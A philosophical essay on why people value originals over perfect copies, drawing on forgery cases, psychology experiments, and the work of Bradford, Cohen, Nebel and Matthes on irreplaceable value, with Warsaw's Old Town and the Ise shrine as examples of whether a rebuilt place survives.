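In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius announced the discovery of an unknown Vermeer, *The Disciples at Emmaus*, and the Boijmans museum in Rotterdam acquired it. Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter with a grudge against the critics, had recently painted it on an old canvas, using a synthetic resin to make the paint as hard as if it had dried for centuries. He sold several more forged Vermeers, one of which reached Hermann Göring. After the war the Dutch authorities arrested Van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He defended himself by confessing to the forgeries, and painted another in front of witnesses to prove he could. According to *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012), the value of the *Emmaus* plummeted overnight, although the painting itself had not changed.

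The *Emmaus* raises the same question as the duplicate of the *View of Delft*, that of what a picture can lack when it looks exactly as good as people thought it did. Unlike the duplicate, the *Emmaus* was not a copy, because Vermeer never painted that composition.

Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that a forgery lacks nothing aesthetically, because a painting's beauty depends on what people can see in it. Who painted it is as irrelevant to its beauty as how old the painter was at the time. Lessing did find a fault in Van Meegeren's *Emmaus*, but it concerned the painting's place in the history of art. Vermeer had found a new way to paint, and Van Meegeren repeated it nearly three centuries later, when it was no longer an achievement of the same kind. On this view, someone can accept the duplicate of the *View of Delft* without loss if they valued the painting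 only for its beauty, but not if they valued it as an original contribution to painting.

Nelson Goodman replied in *Languages of Art* (1968) that people can learn to see differences they now miss. He imagined having Rembrandt's *Lucretia* beside a perfect imitation, knowing which was which but being unable to tell them apart by looking. He argued that the knowledge still matters because it is evidence that there may be a difference he could learn to see. It gives him a reason to look at the two pictures differently now, to train himself to see it. Van Meegeren's career supports Goodman's argument. While experts accepted Van Meegeren's *Emmaus* as a Vermeer, it helped to set the standard for what a Vermeer looked like, and later forgeries could pass by resembling it. Once experts had removed the forgeries from the accepted Vermeers, even amateurs could see the differences much more easily.

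Nobody can be sure that a real copy is perfect, so the possibility that a trained eye might eventually notice a difference is a good reason to keep track of which canvas is which. The imagined duplicate of the *View of Delft* has no hidden difference for anyone to find, so if the original is still preferable, it must be for some other reason.

In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), Denis Dutton argued that every work of art is the result of a performance, and that appreciating it involves recognising what somebody achieved. Suppose a listener is thrilled by a very fast piano passage and then learns that an engineer sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but the listener was admiring a skill that no pianist had exercised. A forgery similarly misrepresents an achievement. Dutton's view also casts doubt on Lessing's separation of beauty from history, because much of the praise people give a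 painting, such as for its daring or economy, is for what the painter did.

Dutton's argument explains why the machine's copy is not Vermeer's achievement, but it may not explain why an admirer of Vermeer needs the original canvas. A good recording lets people admire a pianist who died decades ago, and a perfect copy with an honest label would let them study every decision Vermeer made about light and colour. To prefer the original, they must also care about the object he worked on, as people care about Lincoln's pen. People may care about the canvas because of what Vermeer achieved on it, but they can admire the painting without that attachment.

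Constantine Sandis, in *An Honest Display of Fakery* (2016), defends museums that exhibit replicas as long as they are open about it. His defence is useful because Van Meegeren combined imitation with lying, and it is easy to blame the imitation for the faults of the lying. An honest copy can travel to places where the original would be at risk, and can show how a damaged work once looked. Many Greek bronzes survive only as Roman marble copies, which people now treasure both for the lost designs and as ancient objects. A copy can therefore preserve a great deal of the original and acquire its own history over time, but it doesn't acquire the original's history.

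The legal scholar Adler (2023) argues that the art market depends on a "norm of authenticity" that is often arbitrary and ultimately an agreed fiction. If she is right, the price of a Vermeer is poor evidence of what the original has that a copy lacks. People may still care about originals for reasons that do not come from the market.

### Experiments on originals and duplicates

Children prefer some originals to copies before they can know much about markets. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed children a conjurer's cabinet presented as a machine that could copy any object. The children were three to six years old, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. They were less willing to accept a copy of the toy or blanket they slept with than a copy of another favourite toy. A quarter refused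 to let the machine copy the thing they slept with, and most of the others wanted the original back.

In a second study, six-year-olds compared a metal goblet with its copy. When the experimenters said that the goblet was special because it was made of silver, the children thought the copy was worth as much. When they said that it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, the children often thought the original was worth more. The result for the silver goblet makes it unlikely that the children simply distrusted anything that came out of the machine. They seem to have thought that the machine could copy the silver but not the goblet's connection to its past owner.

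Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, tested two explanations of why adults value original artworks more than duplicates. One is that people value the work as a creative performance, an idea for which Newman cites Dutton, as the artists' organisation a-n reports. The other is contagion, the idea that physical contact leaves something of the artist in the object. They ran five experiments with hypothetical scenarios. Jarrett describes two of them:

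- 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half of them read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they tended to give the pictures similar values. The other half read that one artist had copied the other. They valued the copy especially low and the earlier painting especially high.
- 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making a piece of furniture, either by hand or largely by machine. They valued the sculpture much more when the sculptor had worked by hand. For the furniture, the method made far less difference.

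The first result is hard to explain by contagion, because whoever painted the second picture touched it just as much in both stories. The second result fits contagion better, though a reader might also think that a sculptor who works by hand achieves more. Neither experiment used exact duplicates like those the machine made for the *View of Delft*; the two bridge paintings only showed the same scene. Participants who priced the copy low may also have been guessing what other people would pay.

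Newman, Bartels and Smith later tested whether people think a duplicate could be the same work. Adults were less likely to accept a duplicate artwork than a duplicate tool as a continuation of the original, according to Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People*. The researchers also gave 303 adults a story about a painting called *Dawn*, varying details such as the artist's physical contact with it. Participants more often denied that the duplicate was the same painting when the artist had painted the original himself. Some explained that he had poured his heart and soul into the original.

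In the newest extension, *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects*, Hartley, Colbourne and colleagues (2025) asked 67 English schoolchildren aged 5 to 11 to give objects either one star or five. In the first of three studies, each child rated 16 pairs in which one object belonged to a famous character and the other to an ordinary person, such as Captain America's shield and "my brother's shield". The older half of the children, who averaged about ten, were more likely to give five stars to the famous character's object than to the ordinary person's. The younger half, who averaged about seven, showed no significant difference. This is a little surprising after the result with the Queen's goblet, but the objects in each pair were similar rather than identical, and the famous owners were fictional.

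By contrast, children rated villains' attractive possessions, such as Cruella de Vil's coat, lower than ordinary people's equivalents. Hartley and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that children value famous people's things for their scarcity, since a villain's coat is as scarce as a hero's. They think that children treat the owner's qualities as passing into the object. Their third study only partly supports this. Physical contact with a villain lowered an object's value, but children valued heroes' possessions about equally whether or not the hero had worn them.

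Chan and colleagues are also trying to replicate a finding on contagion in adults from a 2011 study of celebrity possessions. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews research plans before researchers collect their data, accepted their protocol in 2025.

There is only weak evidence that original artworks give people better experiences than copies do. *Is there any (emotional) difference between seeing art in the museum* compared people who saw originals in European museums with people who saw high-quality digital replicas in a laboratory. Ratings of liking, beauty and meaningfulness tended to be higher in the museum, but the differences were negligible to small, and the building may have contributed to them. *Emotional responses to art in situ and on screen* cites a meta-analysis that also suggests a small effect, which varies between studies. If people value originals far more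 than copies but enjoy them only slightly more, they probably value originals for more than enjoyment.

Newman stresses in Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* that the experimental results concern how people think about the value of originals, not what makes originals valuable. But the results do help identify which reasons a better world model would threaten. If a collector pays more for a bronze because he thinks something of the sculptor has soaked into it, he is relying on a false belief about bronze. Once he gives up that belief, he loses that reason for paying more, much as physicists dropped caloric when they stopped believing that heat was a fluid.

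But he can still care that the sculptor's hands shaped this piece of metal, which is true on any ordinary account of the past. *The Vanity of Small Differences* similarly argues that contagion effects are not clearly irrational even if they are rooted in magical thinking. Hood, who explains the preference for originals by a belief in hidden essences, gives the example of a polystyrene cup that becomes irreplaceable when it turns out to be the last one Elvis Presley drank from. Someone can reject the essence and still accept that Elvis drank from the cup. Whether that fact gives anyone a reason to keep the cup is an ethical question that surveys of what people would pay can't answer. The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* suggests that finding an object to be authentic should be only the start of our evaluation of it.

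### Bradford's account of irreplaceable value

Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, assumes that people are right to treasure some originals and asks what the value of those originals consists in. She imagines that a demon destroys the Sistine Chapel and the best living architects and artists then build a new chapel with even more impressive art. The world now contains at least as much total value as before. If only the total mattered, nobody would have any reason to mourn the old chapel, and there might even have been a reason to knock it down. Bradford finds this implication appalling and concludes that we have reasons to preserve and cherish such a thing that are different from reasons to bring about more value.

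Bradford's explanation depends on properties that nothing can newly acquire, which she calls unreinstantiable. A wall can become red tomorrow, but nothing can newly acquire the property "painted by Michelangelo", because he is dead. More than one thing can have the same unreinstantiable property, as all of Michelangelo's frescoes do.

Almost every object, even a dirty penny, has some property that nothing can newly acquire. To avoid Matthes's proliferation problem, Bradford counts an object's value as irreplaceable only when the object has that value because of such properties. The Sistine Chapel ceiling is valuable partly because Michelangelo painted it. A perfect copy would not be by Michelangelo, and no further work could change that.

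The proposal seems to need an enormous list of basic goods. Fred Astaire's tap shoes, a fragment of the *Titanic* and a button from a First World War uniform are valuable because of their different histories. If "owned by Fred Astaire" and "part of the *Titanic*" each make things good in their own right, a theory of value needs millions of such entries. Bradford avoids this by adding a second level. "Made during the Qin dynasty" makes a thing an antique, and being an antique is what makes it good. "Made in 19th century Texas" can make something else good in the same way. Being an antique is a general property, and "manifestation of great talent" is another. The list of basic goods can then be fairly short, although the histories behind them are endless.

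The problem with this solution is that a new chapel could also manifest great talent, perhaps more than the old one. If the ceiling is good only because of that general property, it is hard to see why the new chapel would not be valuable in the same way, and the ceiling would then be replaceable by Matthes's test. Bradford can answer that the way in which a thing is valuable includes the facts that give it the general property. The ceiling manifests talent by being Michelangelo's work, and nothing new can do that. But then there are as many ways of being valuable as there are histories. That may be acceptable, but it keeps her list of goods short only by moving the variety into the ways of having them.

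A second objection is that the account makes everything irreplaceable. Suppose Nathan enjoys a sunset whose exact combination of tangerine and cerise may never occur again. Bradford replies that colours are repeatable properties, and that an unrepeatable combination of them is not enough to make the sunset irreplaceable. The objector can then point to the specks of dirt in the clouds, each of which has its own unrepeatable past and contributes a little to the colour.

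Bradford answers that a property has to be central to explaining why the thing is good. Other specks would have made the sunset just as good. By contrast, the patina on an early 19th-century Shaker chair built up over two hundred years of household use, and the same dirt applied last year would be a fake patina. She accepts that centrality comes in degrees and does not say how much is enough. She also accepts that some sunsets have irreplaceable value. If Nathan is watching one with a dying close friend he will not see again, the friend's presence is central to the value of the evening. Nathan has reason to savour the evening and make it last, which is how she thinks people should respond to irreplaceable value.

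Other values can outweigh irreplaceable value on this account. Bradford imagines a demon who will destroy *Make a Wish Cottage*, a sentimental picture by the popular painter Thomas Kinkade, unless someone lives on thin gruel for the rest of their life. The picture is irreplaceable, but the person should let the demon destroy it, because it has much less value than the well-being they would give up. The same sacrifice might be worth making to save Monet's *Water Lilies*.

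### Uniqueness and the last Stradivarius

It is tempting to say that the original *View of Delft* is better than the copy because there is only one of it. In Bradford's *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, she argues that uniqueness adds no value of this kind. Her argument uses the common assumption that if something is good for its own sake, there is some reason to bring about more of it. (She uses "intrinsic value" for what this report calls final value.)

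If being unique made a good thing better, there would be some reason to make good things more unusual. One could make a Stradivarius violin more unusual by painting it with green and white stripes, or by destroying the other Stradivarius violins, of which about 650 survive. Bradford thinks there is no reason at all to do either. Someone might reply that there is a tiny reason, since uniqueness adds very little value, and that the loss of the other violins would greatly outweigh it.

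Bradford answers by imagining that only one Stradivarius is left. People would go to extraordinary lengths to protect it, whereas musicians now take these violins on aeroplanes and in taxis. If defenders of uniqueness say it adds very little value, they cannot explain why our reasons to protect the last violin would be so much stronger. But if they say it adds enough value to explain this, they must accept that there is a strong reason to destroy the other 649.

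She proposes instead that irreplaceable value has a degree as well as an amount. The amount depends on how good the violin is. The degree depends on how many things share the relevant unrepeatable property, and it rises steeply as they disappear, roughly as 1/*x* for *x* surviving violins. A higher degree strengthens the reasons to protect each survivor, but it does not make the world better, so nobody has a reason to raise it. If the curve were exactly 1/*x*, the reasons due to degree would have the same total strength whether one violin survived or 650. That suggests they are reasons to ensure that at least one Stradivarius survives.

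An agent that treats every value as a quantity to increase could not use this proposal safely. If we gave it a number that goes up as violins disappear, it would have a motive to burn violins. It would need a separate rule to protect what exists.

Bradford also rejects Matthes's verdict that two matching Warhol silk screens are both replaceable. She grants that a collector who loses one can replace it with the other. But if a print burns, the world has one fewer thing made by Warhol, and no one can make another. Both points seem right, because the first is about whether something that already exists can make good the collector's loss, and the second is about whether anything new could make good the world's. If being Vermeer's work was part of what made the *View of Delft* valuable, the machine's copy can't make good either kind of loss.

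### What an agent that knows only patterns can prefer

Suppose an agent adopts a world model in which a state records which patterns exist and how many instances there are of each, but not where any instance has been. The original *View of Delft* is in the gallery and the exact copy is in the storeroom. If someone swaps them, the state does not change, because it still contains two instances of one pattern. The agent scores only states, so it must be indifferent to the swap, and also to which canvas burns in a fire. It can prefer two canvases to one, but it cannot prefer the original to the copy, because its model does not distinguish them.

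Adding locations to the model would not be enough. The agent could then favour "the canvas in the gallery", but if somebody swapped the two canvases overnight, it would protect the copy now in the gallery and neglect Vermeer's original.

Including patterns that extend through time in the new model would be enough. Vermeer's brushstrokes, three and a half centuries of sales and cleanings, and the canvas on the wall today would belong to one long pattern, and only the original canvas would lie at the end of it. The new model would contain the original's history under another description, so composition could recover the preference. This depends on the model representing how things are connected over time, which it could still do if the agent no longer treated objects as basic parts of the world.

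If those connections are missing, the agent might fall back on its old model and give each canvas an even chance of being the original. It would then try to protect both, since losing either would halve the chance that the original survives. This is more cautious than discarding the value, and it would probably save the painting. But the question of which canvas is the original comes from a world model that the agent has given up. Unlike a visitor who wonders whether Lincoln wore a hat, the agent believes that its question has no answer.

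The loss also affects only some arts. Goodman called painting autographic, meaning that even the most exact duplicate does not count as genuine. Music and literature are allographic, so a correctly spelled copy of a novel is as genuine an instance of the novel as any other. An agent that knew only patterns could preserve *Middlemarch*, though it could not distinguish George Eliot's manuscript from an exact facsimile.

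Of Bradford's two levels, the agent might hope to lose only "painted by Michelangelo" and keep "manifestation of great talent". Whether it can depends on what talent is. If talent is visible in a design, the agent can still recognise it, but it will find just as much in a copy. If Dutton is right that a work manifests talent because somebody achieved something in making it, then talent also depends on history, and an agent whose world model has no histories loses both levels. The agent certainly loses "antique", since an exact copy made this morning has the same pattern as a thing made in the Qin dynasty.

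The two levels are more helpful when a discovery corrects an object's history without removing all histories. Suppose scholars learned that an unknown assistant had painted the Sistine ceiling. In her paper on uniqueness, Bradford treats properties such as "painted by Monet" as making a painting good in themselves. On that simpler view, the ceiling would lose one of the properties that made it valuable. With two levels, it would still manifest great talent, but because of a different unrepeatable fact, that the assistant painted it. Visitors who had come for the painting could keep nearly everything they valued in it, unlike those who had come because it was Michelangelo's.

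The *Emmaus* fared worse because people had also been wrong about its general properties. It showed Van Meegeren's talent, which was considerable but mostly a talent for imitation, and it was not old, having been painted in about 1937.

An agent could also keep valuing the general property but lose track of the particular ceiling. Suppose its new model includes talent as an achievement, but records only how much talent the world's artworks show in total, not which works show it. The agent would still value great talent, and could spend generously on training painters and building chapels. But it would accept an offer to replace the Sistine Chapel with a better one. To refuse, it would need to keep track of that ceiling, the fact that Michelangelo painted it, and what was good about his painting it.

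## An old college and a rebuilt city

G. A. Cohen's favourite example in the paper that mentions his eraser is All Souls, the Oxford college where he was a professor. According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings, he wrote the paper in response to a proposal that the college accept outside funding. Cohen was firmly opposed to the Conservative Party, but he wanted to keep All Souls as it was. Others persuaded him to use a fictional college instead, for fear that readers would mock him for defending his own elite institution. After Cohen's death, Otsuka restored All Souls as the example, partly, he says, to preserve a thing of value that might otherwise be lost.

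A museum that wants to keep the *View of Delft* has to look after one canvas. What keeping All Souls involves is less clear, because the college has replaced its fellows many times and could also change its rules, buildings or purpose. Someone who wants to keep it needs a reason to prefer it to a better college and a view about which changes it could survive. The question of survival is more pressing for the Old Town of Warsaw, which German forces destroyed and Poles rebuilt. A person who changes their mind about what a town is may also change their mind about whether the one they loved still exists.

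### Cohen's two ways of valuing

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He thinks people can value a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it. They may value it because of its special relation to them, as Cohen valued his eraser, or as the particular valuable thing it is. Someone could value All Souls in the second way without having been there.

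Even a new thing can be valued as a particular. Matthes quotes Cohen's claim that there is a reason not to destroy a picture for its pigment, even if the artist finished it five minutes ago and the pigment would make a better picture. Other reasons can outweigh this one. Cohen allows that it could be right to demolish a building to make way for the greatest building ever, and that someone who agreed with the demolition could still be distraught at losing the old building.

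Cohen supports the bias by considering what it is to cherish something. We can decide to use a kettle until a better one comes along, but we can't decide to cherish a statue until a better one comes along, even if that is what happens. He thinks that someone who happily gives up a fine statue for a slightly finer one has treated the first as a mere container for beauty.

### An example with numbers

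Suppose All Souls is worth 10, a college that could replace it is worth 12, and the reason to keep what exists counts for 3. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection, states Cohen's rule as a formula. An agent should replace *x* with *y* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*),

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* has because it exists. Here the gain is 12 − 10 = 2, which is less than 3, so the agent keeps All Souls. It would accept a replacement worth 14.

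Now suppose that the founders had built the better college first, and somebody proposes to replace it with one just like All Souls. The agent refuses again, because the change would lose 2 in value even without counting the reason to keep what exists. The agent therefore keeps All Souls in the first case and the better college in the second, although it had the same two colleges to choose from.

No ranking of end states can express these preferences if the states specify only which college stands at the end. Let *U*(O) be the value of ending with the old college and *U*(N) the value of ending with the new one. The agent's first choice requires *U*(O) > *U*(N) and its second requires *U*(N) > *U*(O), so no numbers satisfy both. A tie would make the agent indifferent, but the agent has a definite preference each time. Adding 3 for existence doesn't help, because whichever college stands at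 the end exists by then and gets the 3. The totals would be 13 for the old college and 15 for the new one, so the agent would always choose the new one.

A ranking of whole histories can express the preferences. Suppose each history gets the value of the college that stands at the end, minus 3 if the agent gave up another college to get it.

| College at the start | College at the end | Value of the history |
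|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10 |
| Old | New | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| New | New | 12 |
| New | Old | 10 − 3 = 7 |

If the agent starts with the old college, keeping it scores 10 and replacing it scores 9, so the agent keeps it. If it starts with the new college, keeping it scores 12 and replacing it scores 7, so the agent keeps that one too. If the site is empty, no college is lost either way, so the agent builds the new one. De Blanc's utility function could represent this agent only if each state it scores included the history that led to it.

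Ranking histories also answers two of Bader's objections. He points out that if existence adds value, the new college will gain that value too once it exists. The agent should therefore dread the replacement beforehand, when it expects to give up 13 for 12, and be glad of it afterward, when it has 15. In the table, replacing All Souls scores 9 and keeping it scores 10, whether the agent looks forward or back. An agent that replaced the college can still regret it, but has no reason to build a copy of All Souls, since it would then have lost two colleges and would score 10 − 3 − 3 = 4.

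Bader's other case adds a third college, worth 14. The agent should replace All Souls with this one, which gives a history worth 11. If it mistakenly builds the college worth 12, it should keep that college, because the remaining improvement is again only 2. Bader finds it strange that the mistake no longer needs correcting, but the history with the mistake is worth 9, and correcting it would lower that to 8. Similarly, someone who bought the wrong house may wish they had bought the other one and still have no good reason to move.

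Another objection is that if existing gives good things an advantage, perhaps it should give bad things a disadvantage. Then an agent with a prison worth −10 would have reason to replace it with one worth −12, because getting rid of an existing evil counts for 3 and the new prison is only 2 worse. It would have the same reason to move on to a prison worth −14, and so on, counting each step as an improvement. Bader notes that Cohen does not say why the bias should apply only to good things. Anyone who wanted to build the bias into an agent would have to restrict it to them.

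### Historical significance as a source of value

One could say that All Souls was worth 13 all along, instead of accepting a special reason to keep what exists. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, attributes this reply to a consequentialist who thinks an act is right if and only if no alternative would bring about more value. This consequentialist can count historical significance as a source of final value, as Kagan does with Lincoln's pen. The old traditions of All Souls may also raise morale, which has value too. On this view, we should keep the old college if its total value is greater and replace it otherwise.

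This reply can also handle the case in which the founders built the better college first. After a few centuries that college would have a past, and might be worth 15 against a new one's 10. But a consequentialist who says this values the same building differently depending on its past, and so is also ranking histories. The numerical example therefore counts against any view that ignores the past, but not against consequentialism in general.

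Cohen and this consequentialist still disagree about recent things. A picture finished five minutes ago has hardly any historical significance, so the consequentialist can value it only for its beauty, whereas Cohen thinks there is already a special reason to keep it.

Sass himself thinks the consequentialist's reply leaves something out. Suppose a town could demolish its cathedral to build a theme park. Many people would keep the cathedral. Now suppose that the town has neither and must choose which to build. A new cathedral would eventually become as significant as the existing one, and Sass stipulates that it would do so by the time the park had its permits and could open. People might still reasonably choose the park. He gives an example of how the strengths of the reasons could compare:

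- The reason to preserve the cathedral has a weight of 98, but the reason to build it has a weight of only 90.
- The reasons to preserve and to build the theme park both have a weight of 95.

With these weights, the town should keep a cathedral it has but build a park if it has neither. The consequentialist can answer that people who want to save the cathedral believe it is more valuable, whatever the example stipulates. Sass prefers to explain the difference by respect. Demolishing a war memorial to build a theme park would insult the dead, but building the park on an empty site, with a smaller memorial elsewhere, would not necessarily do so. He accepts that a historic building should usually make way for a vital hospital.

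### Nebel's three versions of conservatism

Cohen's critics have asked why existing things should have any advantage. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three answers and attributes the first to Cohen.

**Existential conservatism** holds that if an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something as good or better. Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he doesn't think it follows that we have reason to preserve them. Suppose someone loses one of Princess Diana's dresses in acquiring another that she values equally and for the same reason. It isn't obvious that she has more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful.

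He also gives three kinds of counterexample. A chalk drawing on a pavement may be valuable for its own sake, but nobody has reason to make it last forever. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but we would happily exchange it for a more pleasant one. The third kind concerns restoration. Suppose All Souls becomes a Christian rock label that hosts birthday parties for small children, and the fellows can reverse the changes immediately. Cohen would surely want them to. But existential conservatism implies that they have a reason to preserve the college as it now is, provided it still has some final value, and no reason to bring back what they had before.

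**Attitudinal conservatism**, which Nebel finds in the work of Samuel Scheffler, is the view that our valuing something gives us reason to preserve it, provided it is worth valuing. This explains why existing things have an advantage, since people can become attached only to things they are acquainted with, and nobody is acquainted with a college that doesn't exist yet. It also allows the fellows to want the old All Souls back, because they may still be attached to it.

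Nebel objects that this view protects too little. He does not value opera himself, but he thinks it would be wrong to let it disappear if he could easily prevent that. The view would also give no protection to a great painting that nobody has ever appreciated or a wilderness that nobody has seen. He also worries about letting people remain attached to things that are gone. If remembering the old college is enough to give the fellows a reason to bring it back, vividly imagining a future college might give them a reason to build that one instead.

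Nebel's own proposal, **object-affecting conservatism**, starts from the idea that people are worth caring about for their own sakes, so we have reason to want things to go well for them. He is inclined to say the same of artworks, ecosystems and friendships. If this applies to colleges, we have reason to preserve All Souls because demolition would be bad for All Souls. But failing to build a college is not bad for any college, since the college never exists. This fits the table of histories, where an agent loses 3 when it gives up a college and nothing when it leaves one unbuilt. However, we have to accept that things can go well or badly for a college, beyond how they go for its members.

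Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, points out that Nebel's case of restoration is too easy. A Christian rock label is presumably worse than All Souls was, so anyone who cared only about value would also reverse the change. The case is hard when the new institution is at least as good as the old. Object-affecting conservatism then seems to favour the new institution, because the old one has already been harmed and the new one could still be spared harm.

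Quigley defends a looser version of Scheffler's view. People become attached to things by growing familiar with them, and the attachment fades after a loss. The reason to restore the old college is therefore strongest just after the change, and weakens as people get used to the new one. He accepts that someone can be attached to a thing that has never existed, such as a house they have spent years designing. He also thinks people can become attached to things that have no special merit, so attachment can explain why Cohen values his eraser as well as his college.

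To justify such attachments, Quigley uses another of Cohen's ideas, that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their own requirements. He suggests that someone who is always looking for improvements is likely to be unhappy. The habit of becoming attached then has a purpose, contentment, which we could look for other ways to achieve. But asking what All Souls was for still wouldn't help us find a substitute for a fellow who loved it for its own sake. Quigley adds that the benefit of the habit depends on not thinking about it too much, because a fellow who keeps comparing his college with better ones, and then reminds himself that he'd be happier if he stopped, has already lost most of the benefit.

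### Matthes on history and irreplaceability

Matthes rejects Cohen's view that valuable things matter as particulars. He argues that if being a separate bearer of value were enough to make a thing irreplaceable, every umbrella would be irreplaceable, since each is a separate bearer of usefulness. Cohen avoids this by restricting his claim to things with intrinsic value, but Matthes sees no reason for the restriction except that it gives the right answer about umbrellas. Even the restricted claim covers too much. If a child steals the wild flowers you picked from a field full of others just as beautiful, you can pick more and have nothing to regret.

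Appealing to history alone raises the proliferation problem again, since everything has its own history. The history has to make a difference to how the thing is valuable. Matthes describes a man who keeps every object he has ever handled because each has a different past. He mistakenly treats every difference between objects as a difference in value.

Some things that people value for their history have adequate substitutes, as Diana's dresses may. In an example Matthes borrows from the philosopher Christopher Grau, a collector who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played can accept any of Hendrix's guitars, but a collector who wants the one he played at Woodstock cannot.

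Two imaginary cases show that historical value and irreplaceability can each exist without the other. In the first, a grandfather's ring splits in two like a cell, and each new ring inherits the original's whole past. Either ring can replace the other, but the family would still value both for their history. In the second, only one umbrella is left in the world and nobody can make more. It is irreplaceable, but people value it for keeping off the rain, as they always did.

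Matthes thinks historically valuable things are distinctive because they connect us with the past. We can't visit the eighteenth century, but we can visit something that was there, such as the desk at which Thomas Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence. Matthes compares the desk to a moon rock in a world where people have forgotten how to travel to the moon. One objection is that such objects are only props for thinking about the past. He replies that thinking about an important place is no substitute for going there. People who stand on the battlefield at Gettysburg get something they could not get by reflecting on the battle at home.

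### Whether the connection is a function

"A connection with the past" sounds like what the desk is for. If it is, we could use functional recovery to find whatever provides that connection in a new world model, and the desk would be no harder to handle than the town council's miasma-free streets.

That depends on what the connection is. If it is a feeling of closeness to Jefferson, the desk is a means of producing the feeling, and a convincing replica would do just as well. But Matthes must mean more than this, because he says his father's ring can justify certain emotions that a stranger's identical ring cannot, even though both might cause them.

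Suppose instead that the connection consists in being in the presence of something that was there. The desk is then one of the things being connected, not a means of producing the connection as a heater produces warmth. Nothing a carpenter made today could replace it, but another object from the same room might. If Jefferson's chair has also survived, a visitor who wanted a connection with the drafting of the Declaration could see the chair instead.

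Functional recovery can therefore move the attachment from one relic to another that shares the relevant past, as the collector could move from one Hendrix guitar to another, but not to anything new. Finding these substitutes also requires the new world model to keep track of which objects were where.

Cohen's attachment to All Souls is harder to transfer to something else. Any of Oxford's other medieval colleges could connect him with medieval Oxford. If he would have refused to exchange All Souls for one of them, either he wanted a connection with All Souls' own past, or he valued the college partly because it was his, as he valued his eraser.

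In later work, Matthes puts less weight on the object. Somhegyi's (2025) review, *Philosophical Reflections on the Significance of Preservation*, quotes a passage from *What to Save and Why* (2025) in which Matthes asks whether conserving an object's meaning might be a different goal from conserving the object. Matthes also argues in the book that conservation should not try to prevent all change, but that people should face change on terms they can accept and have some part in managing it.

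This fits part of the dispute at All Souls, since fellows who lose control of their college to an outside funder have a complaint even if the college improves. But having a say doesn't ensure that people keep what they care about. A fellow could vote on every reform, accept each result as fair, and find after thirty years that nothing he loved about the college was left.

### Warsaw and the question of survival

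In 1944, during the Warsaw Uprising, German forces destroyed more than 85% of the city's historic centre, according to the UNESCO description quoted in Sandalsand's *World Heritage #0030*. After the war, citizens rebuilt the Old Town in a five-year campaign, and UNESCO added it to the World Heritage List in 1980.

The listing was unusual because most of the walls in the Old Town had been built within living memory. Brumann explains in *How to Be Authentic in the UNESCO World Heritage System* that a site has always had to be authentic to qualify, and that the organisers originally meant to follow the Venice Charter of 1964, which put strict emphasis on original material and design.

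UNESCO's reasons for the listing refer to both total destruction and survival. Organization of World Heritage Cities' *Warsaw, Poland* reproduces the criteria, which praise the reconstruction of a city that had been "deliberately and totally destroyed". But the inscription text in Everything Everywhere's *The Historic Centre of Warsaw* describes the care that people took to assure the "survival" of an important testimony of Polish culture. The two statements are compatible only if the buildings perished and something else survived, such as the design of the town or the life that went on in it.

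The Ise shrine in Japan shows how little original material may matter. Every twenty years, carpenters rebuild it to the old design on a neighbouring plot, then take down the previous building. The tradition goes back some thirteen hundred years, although wars interrupted it for more than a century. Wood rots and burns, so people who build with it have often judged a building's authenticity by how it is made, where it stands and what people do in it. A worshipper at Ise need not think of the newest shrine as a copy of a lost one.

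In 1994 a conference in Nara, Japan, drew up the Nara Document on Authenticity, which allows for this way of thinking. Nicodemo's *Cultural heritage is an ongoing process* traces the idea of authenticity from the Venice Charter to the Nara Document. Under the Nara Document, people should judge heritage within the culture it belongs to, rather than by fixed criteria. They may consider its material, but also its form, use, tradition, technique, setting and spirit.

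Whether the same place has survived can depend on which of these fixes its identity:

| | Same material? | Same form? | Same continuing practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw's Old Town after the rebuilding | Mostly not | Largely | Resumed after a break |
| The Ise shrine after a rebuilding | No | Yes | Yes |
| All Souls as a rock label | Yes | Yes | No |

If identity depends on material, the college has survived but the shrine and the Old Town have not. If it depends on continuing practice, the shrine has survived and the college has not, though all its stones are still in place. The Old Town would then be a harder case, because the answer depends on how long a break a practice can survive.

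### How a new world model can save an attachment

Suppose a woman who grew up in the Old Town thinks of a town as the stone and timber it is made of. In 1945 she sees the rubble and concludes that the place she loved no longer exists. Years later she comes to think of a town as something that people maintain on a site by replacing its parts. She has learned nothing new about what happened in Warsaw, but she now believes that the Old Town was badly damaged and that its people repaired it, so the place she loved is outside her window. Conversely, a pilgrim to Ise who became convinced that a building is nothing more than its timbers would have to conclude that his grandparents had prayed at a different shrine.

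These judgments can affect what people ought to do. Suppose Warsaw's planners could either rebuild the Old Town, which was worth 10, or build a modern centre worth 12. Suppose also that losing the Old Town for good counts for 3, as with the college.

- If the rebuilt town would be the same town, rebuilding undoes the loss and gives a history worth 10. The modern centre gives 12 − 3 = 9, so the planners should rebuild.
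- If the rebuilt town would only be a copy, the loss is permanent either way. The copy gives 10 − 3 = 7 and the modern centre still gives 9, so they should build the modern centre.

The planners could agree about the value of both projects and still disagree about what to build, because they disagreed about what a town is. Existential conservatism would not help them, since almost nothing was left to preserve. The attachment Quigley describes would help, because the people of Warsaw still cared about the Old Town after it was destroyed.

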